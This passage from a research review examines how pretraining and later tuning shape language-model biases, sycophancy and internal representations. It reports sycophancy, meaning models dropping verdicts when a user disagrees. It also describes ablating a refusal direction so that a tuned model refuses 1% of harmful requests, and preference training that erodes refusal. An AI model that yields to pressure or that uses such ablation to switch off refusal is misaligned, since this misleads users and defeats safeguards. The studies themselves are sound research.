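The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of short questions that psychologists designed to suggest a quick wrong answer. In a similar question, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. Many people would subtract 40 from 200 and say that the rice cooker costs $160. The correct price is $80, which makes the food processor $120.

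Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 150 reflection questions like this and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. The earliest and smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. A late version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, gave the tempting answer to 86.7% of the reflection questions and the correct answer to 5.3%. Over all 200 questions, it answered 10.5% correctly, while ChatGPT answered 79.5% correctly and GPT-4 97%. The published version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), adds that ChatGPT models remained accurate even when they could not write out their reasoning.

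The later models may have already seen the questions, since the original test dates from 2005 and explanations of it are easy to find. Hagendorff and Fabi had research assistants write new versions, so the models could not have simply recalled the wording, but they could still have recalled the template. A model trained on enough explanations could learn to subtract the difference from the total and halve the result whenever two items have a combined price.

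Exposure to the test in pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-3's pretraining data presumably covered it too. Exposure in post-training is harder to rule out. Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI tuned ChatGPT on such questions, but their results suggest that a small number would have been enough. With 45 solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, almost as many as ChatGPT. Examples can therefore overcome the tempting answer without changing the model's weights, so the absence of that answer from ChatGPT's responses is weak evidence that training erased the tendency to give it.

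Hagendorff and Fabi also tested the price questions without the phrase "more than", which prompts the wrong answer, and text-davinci-003 answered all of them correctly. This confirms that the model was subtracting, but it doesn't show that it could solve the original questions, because the simplified ones are easier and require only subtraction.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports mixed results for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models' answers about word frequencies showed signs of the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, the models did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. The puzzle is famous enough that prior exposure could explain this success as well.

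These comparisons can't show what removed the errors, because GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 may differ in size, training data and tuning all at once, and OpenAI published few details about the later models.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument from two premises to a conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which psychologists call belief bias.

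Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was 46.9 percentage points more accurate when a syllogism's validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, and two models were more accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

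The largest gap mostly reflects a tendency to reject arguments regardless of whether they are believable. Of the 82 arguments where validity and believability agree, 64 are invalid, compared with only 20 of the other 78. A program that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments.

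We can correct for this using the precision and recall that Poddar and colleagues report for each model. These let us calculate how often the model accepted valid and invalid arguments. Applying those rates equally to believable and unbelievable conclusions gives the gap the model would show without any belief bias.

| Model | Reported gap | Gap expected without belief bias | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
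| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 10.9 |

After the correction, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct no longer stands out. Gemma 3 27B, which had appeared to have the opposite of belief bias, has more belief bias than any other model in the table. Its tendency to accept arguments, valid or not, had hidden the effect. The correction is rough because half of the arguments use invented words, and Poddar and colleagues count the conclusions of those arguments as unbelievable. The differences may therefore partly reflect how models handle invented words.

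Plausibility influences some tuned models' judgments of validity, with belief bias of up to about 11 points. The four most accurate models, all at 99% accuracy or above, show almost none. But a model that makes almost no mistakes cannot show much bias in its answers, even if plausibility still affects its internal activations.

### Looking for a trick that isn't there

Each of the nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. The models partly adjusted to the changes, looking for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to the originals and 49.7% of their answers to the altered versions, where the trick was gone. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually didn't look for a trick in the altered versions, but each of the other eight models still did in more than a third of its answers.

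People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, so the altered versions were not inherently harder. Looking for a trick might still be reasonable, because someone who asks "How is that possible?" about an ordinary event seems to imply that it needs a special explanation. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the models' behaviour could be a rational inference from their training data, but argue that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given needed a trick.

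People who read the same questions looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered ones. But the comparison was not quite equal, because the models saw each riddle in a separate conversation. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles in random order, and could notice that some had no trick. A fairer test would give the models the same mix of six riddles in one conversation.

The riddles also suggest that later models may succeed on the Cognitive Reflection Test because they have replaced one heuristic, doing the obvious calculation, with another, distrusting the obvious answer. A model that did this would do well on questions that contain a trick and badly on similar questions that don't. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and different puzzles. Hagendorff and Fabi's questions with the temptation removed would be a good test of it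 on newer models.

The riddle results cover only quick answers, because the nine models ran without extended reasoning. The models might do much better on altered riddles with more time to reason, since reasoning at length made o1 much less sensitive to how common a task is.

### Base models beside their tuned versions

Developers of open models often release both the base model and a tuned version. Because the two differ little in size and pretraining, comparing them makes it easier to see what post-training changed.

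*Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) studied one such pattern, the tendency to predict that text will repeat itself, in seven base models and eight tuned ones. Each model classified a series of words as living or nonliving, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Each target word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. Ren and Wang measured how much the log-probability of the right answer, minus that of the wrong one, had risen by the fourth appearance.

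In the base models it rose by between 5.0 and 6.9, however many words came between repetitions. The tuned models gained less, and in most of them the gain shrank as the distance grew. For Llama 3 8B, the average rise was 6.89 in the base model and 2.05 in the tuned one. In two tuned models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, repetition made the right answer less likely. Forty people who took a similar test answered faster when words were repeated, taking 539 milliseconds on average by the fourth time instead of 648. Their gain also shrank with distance, but repetition never slowed them down.

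Much of the base models' gain came from their earlier answers. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, only about 15% of the gain remained. Seven of the eight tuned models now did worse on repeated words. In a second experiment, in which models filled gaps in sentences, the base models' gains were again larger and lasted longer.

Ren and Wang then disabled the ten attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) whose attention to earlier occurrences of a word best predicted the gain. The gain fell from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the tuned version. Most tuned models still attended to earlier occurrences, although this had little to do with how much they gained. This could be suppression, in which the model still finds the earlier word but relies on it less.

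The tuned models received the questions in a chat format and the base models did not, which may account for some of the difference between them. Ren and Wang also can't use the released models to separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. And because repeating the earlier answer was normally correct, the experiment doesn't show how either kind of model behaves when a familiar answer is wrong.

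Tuning can also make correct knowledge harder to retrieve. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked base and tuned models for the areas of 100 places by giving them unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is". They sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question and counted the most frequent one as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

| Model | Base, sentence completion | Tuned, sentence completion | Tuned, chat |
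|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% |

The tuned models did little better in the chat format, so the unfamiliar prompt cannot explain most of the loss. Khalil and Mourad chose the best wording for each model using the same 100 questions, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. The loss was also unusually large for areas. When Khalil and Mourad ran their full system on six kinds of fact, tuning lowered the score by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both Gemma 3 models, by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and not at all for Gemma 2.

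Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts, because the base model gave the right area in at least one sample for 95% of the questions and the tuned model did so for only 69%. But a small sample cannot distinguish a fact that a model has lost from one that it rarely produces. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. A better test would compare relearning these facts with learning facts that the base model never knew.

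With the same kind of prompt, the loss from tuning was eight percentage points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and thirty for the Gemma 3 model of the same size, so instruction tuning doesn't always cause a large loss. But Google changed both the pretraining and the tuning between the two generations, and comparing the released models can't establish which change caused the difference.

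## Training experiments that separate pretraining from instruction tuning

Two studies of cognitive biases, which share three authors, appear to contradict each other about where the biases come from. The researchers compared released models in the first study and trained their own in the second.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from logical or consistent judgement. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested base models and their tuned versions for three biases documented in people. One is the certainty effect. In the control question, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplies both chances by four, to 80% and 100%, so anyone who prefers the $4,000 gamble in one question should prefer it in the other. Many people instead switch to the $3,000 when it is certain.

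The bias score is the share of treatment questions in which the model chooses the $3,000, minus the share of control questions in which it does. A model that chooses it 90% of the time in the treatment and 70% in the control scores 0.20. The belief bias scores compare arguments in which judging by believability gives the right verdict with arguments about invented things, such as "All zint are thade".

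| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base version on all three measures, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. Tuning appears to create these biases.

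But a model also scores zero if its answer doesn't depend on the question. The certainty questions appeared with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the last option would choose the $3,000 half the time in both versions. In tests of the third bias, the base GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. Itzhak and colleagues also used different methods for the two kinds of model: they had the tuned models write out their choices, but scored the base models by the probability they gave to each option.

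To show the models the question format, some prompts began with examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. These examples raised the base Mistral 7B's certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. They also raised the tuned version's score. The other base models' scores stayed low, so an unfamiliar format explains only part of the gap between base and tuned models. *Instructed to Bias* leaves open whether the biases come from pretraining, tuning or both.

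### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, using a method they call cross-tuning. They started with two open models. The developers of OLMo-7B had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and those of T5-11B had tuned it on Flan, a collection of over a thousand language-processing tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset, and trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds. Biases should be similar in models that share a dataset if they come from the instruction data, and in models that share a base if they come from pretraining.

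They measured 32 biases. They tested thirty of them with two versions of a question, one neutral and one containing a trigger for the bias. In one test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who decides what share of the testing equipment to give to a new protocol. The version with the trigger first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For each pair, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. It is positive when the trigger shifts the answer in the direction typical of people. The other two biases, the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments, are scored as in the earlier study.

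Belief bias gives the clearest picture of the design. These are the average scores over three seeds:

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models above it, whichever dataset they had trained on.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and asked how well the points fell into groups. The silhouette score of one model is

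s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if the grouping is meaningless. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random labels 0.014. Only the grouping by base model did significantly better than shuffled labels.

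A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low. The average distance between models was 1.18 when they shared a base and 1.33 when they didn't, so models with the same base were only 11% closer.

Many of the underlying scores are also small or unstable. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within 0.088 of zero as no bias, and about 60% of the three-seed averages fall in that range. Some of the others depend heavily on the seed. Three OLMo models trained on the same instruction data with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

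To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This limits how far tuning can change the model, so it could make pretraining look more influential than it is. Their models recovered over 85% of the gain in general knowledge from full tuning, but their bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the fully tuned originals, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For example, Flan-T5 scored 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19.

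The instruction-tuning comparison also changes only the dataset, Tulu-2 or Flan, while the base models differ in size, architecture, pretraining data and pretraining task (OLMo was trained to predict the next token, T5 to restore missing stretches of text). The results therefore show that the base model matters more than the choice between these two datasets, but they don't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of size and architecture.

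A replication with Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B removes two of these worries, because the models are much closer in design and other developers had fully tuned them. With six models, three on each base, grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, and grouping by instruction data gave 0.014. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so any one grouping would have a one in ten chance of scoring highest by luck.

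### Latent and observed bias

Itzhak and colleagues reconcile the two studies by distinguishing latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which appears in its answers. On this account, base models already have the biases but seldom express them, and tuning makes them appear more often. The base Mistral's behaviour fits this account, since its certainty score rose as soon as it was shown the format.

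This account assumes a latent bias that the experiments didn't measure. On valid arguments, the base OLMo scored 0.04 and the base T5 −0.03, so one couldn't have predicted from the base models' answers that OLMo would end up below zero and T5 above it. Perhaps neither base model contained the bias, and the two respond differently to the same training. Cross-tuning can't distinguish these possibilities, because models with the same base would end up alike in either case. But if the models differed only in what they were ready to learn, the result wouldn't show that an old pattern had persisted.

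### Changing only the end of pretraining

A cleaner experiment would pretrain identical networks on different text, then instruction-tune them in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a less expensive version that varies only the last part of pretraining.

The experiment began with six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy was then trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained descriptions of harmful requests, unsafe draft replies, and criticisms or revisions of those replies. All six copies then received the same instruction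 tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

After instruction tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. Lu and colleagues then gave all of them the same preference training, using data that rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. Every model then refused fewer harmful requests. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and by 24.0 points in the safety-text model. On the test with the largest gap, the drops were 51.9 and 35.7 points.

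Lu and colleagues saw the same effect when they used reinforcement learning to train the web-text and safety-text models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both models learned at the same pace and reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model.

The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, which counts against the idea that the model had simply memorised refusal phrases. The order of training also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further models on both the safety text and the filtered web pages, in opposite orders. During preference training, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the model trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the model trained on it first.

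Two models that behave alike may still differ, for example, in the probability they assign to refusing. A model that gives its most probable response will refuse whether refusal has a probability of 55% or 95%, but a small shift toward complying would change the response only in the first case. Measuring these probabilities after instruction tuning would show whether the models were as well matched as their refusal rates suggest.

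The safety text reduced interference by making something the model learned in instruction tuning more resistant to damage from later training. This is a lasting effect of pretraining, but it differs from the survival of an old belief or shortcut. However, the safety-text model refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general tests. Its outputs also differed little from the web-text model's when a classifier judged whether they were harmful.

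The effect also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining. The protection was 9.1 points when Lu and colleagues added them after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion (with a large spread between seeds), and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The effect also appeared in a second small model, Pythia-1B, although its copies were not equally likely to refuse at the start. A commercial model trained on trillions of tokens would presumably need a much larger final portion for the same effect.

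### Which answers give way to pressure

If pretraining determined how a model behaves after tuning, models that share a base should have mostly the same weaknesses. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested this for sycophancy, the tendency to abandon an answer because the user disagrees. The study followed 30 models through 741 saved checkpoints, from early pretraining to release.

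Huang and Cai tested each checkpoint on 240 moral questions. In one, someone makes cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts, and uses peanuts instead of chocolate chips because of the allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer, and ran each question once with "wrong" as the verdict and once with "acceptable". The user then either disagreed without giving a reason or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

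Most models already yielded before post-training, but they started doing so at different points in training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of a changed verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when its developers introduced text containing instructions towards the end of pretraining. K2-Horizon yielded from its first available checkpoint, while Apertus 8B yielded little until instruction tuning. Post-training raised the average extra probability in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 0.11.

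The pattern across individual questions has a different history. For each checkpoint, Huang and Cai recorded how much disagreement shifted the log-odds of a changed verdict on every question, and asked how well this record predicted the released model's. Some answers are easily dislodged even without pressure, so they first made the best prediction they could from the checkpoint's answers under neutral conditions (its profile). They then added the record of its responses to pressure and calculated

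I = 1 − SSE(profile + record)/SSE(profile)

where SSE is the sum of squared errors on questions left out of the fitting. I is 0 if the record adds nothing and 1 if it removes all the remaining error.

Across 29 models, the base versions had a median score of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31. Most of the pattern appeared during post-training. In the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 families, the score was between 0.39 and 0.89 after instruction tuning and at least 0.78 after preference training. A sibling (a model with the same base but different post-training) was a much poorer guide than the model's own checkpoint. For Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while a sibling removed only 19%.

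Hermes-3 and Meta's own instruction-tuned model both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base. On the cookie question, for example, the probability that Hermes-3 would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 when the user disagreed, while the probability for Meta's model rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

Five versions of OLMo-3 were exceptions. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning alone, without instruction tuning, and in these the base model's record scored between 0.33 and 0.94. Reinforcement learning alone kept much of the old pattern, while the training routes that began with instruction tuning largely replaced it.

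This contradicts the cross-tuning result less than it seems to. Siblings share a base, so the base can't explain any difference between them, whereas cross-tuning compared different bases, so pretraining could have a large effect. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated their analysis with a separate score for each scenario instead of one average per bias, the silhouette for pretraining fell to 0.066, and the one for instruction data rose to 0.034 and became significant. In both studies, the influence of tuning is easier to see in responses to particular questions than in averages.

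Huang and Cai's measure also excludes anything that the base model's answers under neutral conditions already predict. If a base model is uncertain about a question and the released model inherits that uncertainty, the measure does not count it as carried over. The low scores therefore mean that responses to pressure, beyond the effects of such uncertainty, carry over poorly. Developers usually change the data, method and length of training together from one stage to the next, so the checkpoints show when the pattern formed but not which change caused it.

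### A wrapper around an old skill

None of these experiments began with a base model whose abilities were fully known. Jain and colleagues solved this by building a known ability into their models in two ways. They used a tool called Tracr to translate a short program that counts a chosen letter directly into a transformer's weights. They also trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with special tokens at the start of each string to specify the task and the letter to count.

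Suppose a model has learned to count the letter a and is then fine-tuned to count b. In the fine-tuning data, b always occurs exactly once more than a. For example, "abcbab" has two a's and three b's, so the correct answer is 3. The model can learn to count b, or it can keep counting a and add one. These methods give different answers only on strings that break the pattern. For "aaab", the correct answer is 1, but a model that counts a and adds one will answer 4.

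Models that had seldom counted b in pretraining took the shortcut, so they did well only when the rule held. Jain and colleagues then looked for the wrapper, the small part added in fine-tuning that converted the old count into the new answer, by finding which neurons to delete to restore the model's performance on its original task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count a again, and it became worse at counting b.

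They also retrained models to count a after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b. Models that had plenty of practice with b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that learned to count b in pretraining and then learned to count a needed 4,500 steps, and it reached perfect accuracy only with the larger of two learning rates. All the fine-tuned models therefore relearned a faster than the comparison model learned it, but those that had relied on the shortcut needed only about a third fewer steps.

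Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper. When the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut, a larger learning rate changed which letters the Tracr models attended to, but when the data contained the shortcut, the models kept attending to the old letter.

These results may not fully carry over to real language models, because the toy tasks make a wrapper unusually easy to find. Tokens at the start of each string indicate which skill to use, so the skills never compete over the same input, and the old answer needs only a trivial adjustment. In a real model, a belief about physics or a habit of looking for tricks affects many kinds of text, and no single operation converts the old answer into the right one.

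Jain and colleagues checked their conclusions on models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include features such as a plot twist on request, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The loss fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the comparison models never reached.

The stories themselves are weaker evidence. Several of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before the retraining began. Only one fine-tuning method, tried with two learning rates, brought the share down to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models fine-tuned this way wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the comparison model did so in 31%. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based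 on about sixteen stories. The two models would then differ from the comparison model by only two to four stories, which could easily be chance.

The results from the story models make it more plausible that ordinary fine-tuning leaves old skills in place, but these models are tiny and were fine-tuned only briefly. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, representations outlasted the corresponding outputs but decayed as training continued. The description of fine-tuning as a wrapper around old skills may therefore fit an early stage of tuning better than the final result.

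### Reinforcement learning settles on one format

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model already produces, so it should depend heavily on pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) examined this by pretraining models of 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text. The text included three sets of solved problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems, with no instruction tuning in between.

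A smaller model with all three sets in its pretraining came to write almost only TinyGSM code within the first pass over the training problems, at the same time as its largest gain in accuracy. Other mixtures also led to a single dominant format, though not always this one. In the larger model, trained on the same three sets, the dominant format was ordinary language.

The format that wins need not be the most common one at the start. One of the smaller models initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in that of TinyGSM, but switched to TinyGSM. The toy model of reinforcement learning suggests why. If p is the share of solutions in format 1, and the two formats have fixed accuracies r₁ and r₂, then

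dz/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

where z is again the log-odds of p. The shares affect only the speed, and the direction depends on which format is more accurate.

But the model doesn't always settle on the more accurate format either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. This time it settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its accuracy suffered. Training improves the formats' accuracies at different rates, so an inferior format could perhaps take the lead early and keep it. This result comes closest to hindrance in this group of experiments, because more pretraining on one format led the model to a worse way of solving the problems even though it already had a better one.

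These runs also test the prediction that a penalty on divergence preserves preferences that don't affect the reward. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, the model came to use one format almost exclusively, whereas at 0.01 it still wrote some solutions in ordinary language and final accuracy was similar. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the penalty is weak. If a format starts with 28% of the solutions, switching to it entirely produces a divergence of log(1/0.28), or 1.27. At a β of 0.001, this lowers the reward by 0.0013, so an accuracy gain of little more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to offset it. A reward that ignores format can still strongly favour one if the model makes fewer mistakes in it.

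Counting formats doesn't show whether the ones that became less common were erased or suppressed. The models did lose some variety. With the weaker penalty, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem would be correct fell towards the end of training, even though single attempts had become more accurate.

### Which regularities survive

A pattern can also survive because nothing in the tuning counteracts it. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied a simple lookup. Given the string "k 7 m 2 p" and the query "m", one task is to return the character to the right, 2, and the other is to return the character to the left, 7. Their theoretical analysis found the two tasks equally hard for a transformer, but Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters were consistently better at returning the character to the right. This held even when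 the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" did not cause the difference.

Veitsman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Next-token prediction constantly rewards a model for finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it (induction), but rarely for copying what came before it. Instruction-tuned versions showed a similar asymmetry. Fine-tuning on the lookup tasks themselves removed it for tasks that a transformer can in theory learn in a way that extends to longer inputs. The limitation remained for tasks without that guarantee, such as finding what follows the last of several occurrences. A failure that persists after tuning can therefore come from the architecture rather than from pretraining.

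The amount of tuning therefore matters less than what it rewards. The asymmetry survives general instruction tuning, presumably because the data contains few tasks that depend on looking to the left. A modest amount of direct practice on such tasks removes the asymmetry from the model's answers. Leftward lookup may still have been slower to learn, since both directions could reach the same accuracy at different speeds. The sycophancy results are similar. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on how to respond to users, changed which answers the model abandons to agree with the user. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved much more of the original pattern.

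Old patterns also last when the new task can use them. For the network that counted a's and added one, fine-tuning favored keeping the original skill because the data rewarded every answer built on it. By contrast, a model writes each mathematical solution in only one format, so rewarding one format makes the others less likely.

How often a pattern occurred in pretraining is, by comparison, a poor predictor of whether it survives. In one of Zhao and colleagues' models, a less frequent format prevailed over the most frequent one. The same safety text protected Lu and colleagues' models much more when it came at the end of pretraining than when it came 500 million tokens earlier. Frequency may matter more for facts, which can appear thousands of times in the same form, but none of these experiments tested this by varying how often a fact appeared and then trying to change it.

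## What probes and activation swaps find before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak and colleagues assumed that base models have biases that rarely show in their answers, but researchers cannot confirm this from answers alone. With an open model, they can also examine the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token, to check whether a property is present before tuning, whether it remains afterwards, and whether the model uses it.

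### Fitting a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. We give it several hundred labelled statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and record its activations at one layer and one position, often the last token of the prompt. Each statement becomes a vector h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe then calculates

p = σ(w·h + b)

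where p is the estimated probability that the statement is true, σ is the function used earlier to turn a logit into a probability, and w and b are values that we fit to the labels. The model itself doesn't change. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe is to classify the statement as true. A simpler method takes w to be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

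A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples, so we test it on statements we didn't use to fit it, preferably about other subjects. To compare a model before and after tuning, we fit the probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned model. If it still works, the tuned model encodes the property along a similar direction. If it fails but a new probe fitted on the tuned model works, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the information may be gone or may have moved somewhere a linear probe at this layer cannot find it.

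A probe can also reach high accuracy because of its capacity to learn. In a control task, researchers replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, such as a random category for each word in the vocabulary, and train the same kind of probe on them. If it does almost as well as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

Another check compares probes with a classifier that sees only the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes to tell whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The probes fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, as they should. But on short chat messages, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did better than most of the probes, with a sensitivity of 1.73 against the probes' median of 1.35. (Sensitivity, written d′, is 0 for guessing, 1 when a random AI text scores higher than a random human text 76%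 of the time, and negative when human texts tend to score higher.) So the probes show that the models' activations retained information about authorship, but not that the models had computed anything that simple word counts would miss.

### Truth keeps its direction and refusal doesn't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They calculated a truth direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. These are the accuracies on the activations of Llama's Instruct version:

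| Test statements | Instruct model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe did better on three sets and worse on three, and never lost more than 2.3 percentage points. The results were similar for a version of Llama with supervised tuning only, and for Mistral.

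To test whether the direction affects answers, Du and colleagues steered the model by adding the direction to its activations for false statements and subtracting it from those for true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model becomes certain of the opposite answer. The Instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's direction always scored within 0.04 of it.

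Steering is less independent of the answers than it looks, because the researchers took the direction from the last position in the prompt, just before the word TRUE or FALSE. The direction may therefore partly represent the word the model is about to write. Laubrock similarly notes that steering tests at the answer position largely restate the difference between the answers.

Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a refusal direction for both the base and Instruct versions of Llama, then tested each direction on the Instruct model. That model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own direction from its activations lowered this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made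 it refuse only 8%.

The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%. The direction may therefore have described refusal poorly even in the base model, so its failure in the Instruct model doesn't prove that tuning replaced a working mechanism. However, adding the direction to the version with only supervised tuning made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests. Tuning seems to have built most of the Instruct model's refusal mechanism, perhaps partly from something the base model already had.

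### Encoded but not used

A probe can find information that has no influence on the model's answer. Laubrock found a case of this with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", in six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The table compares each model's own answers with the results of a probe fitted to that model. The maximum possible d′ was 4.54.

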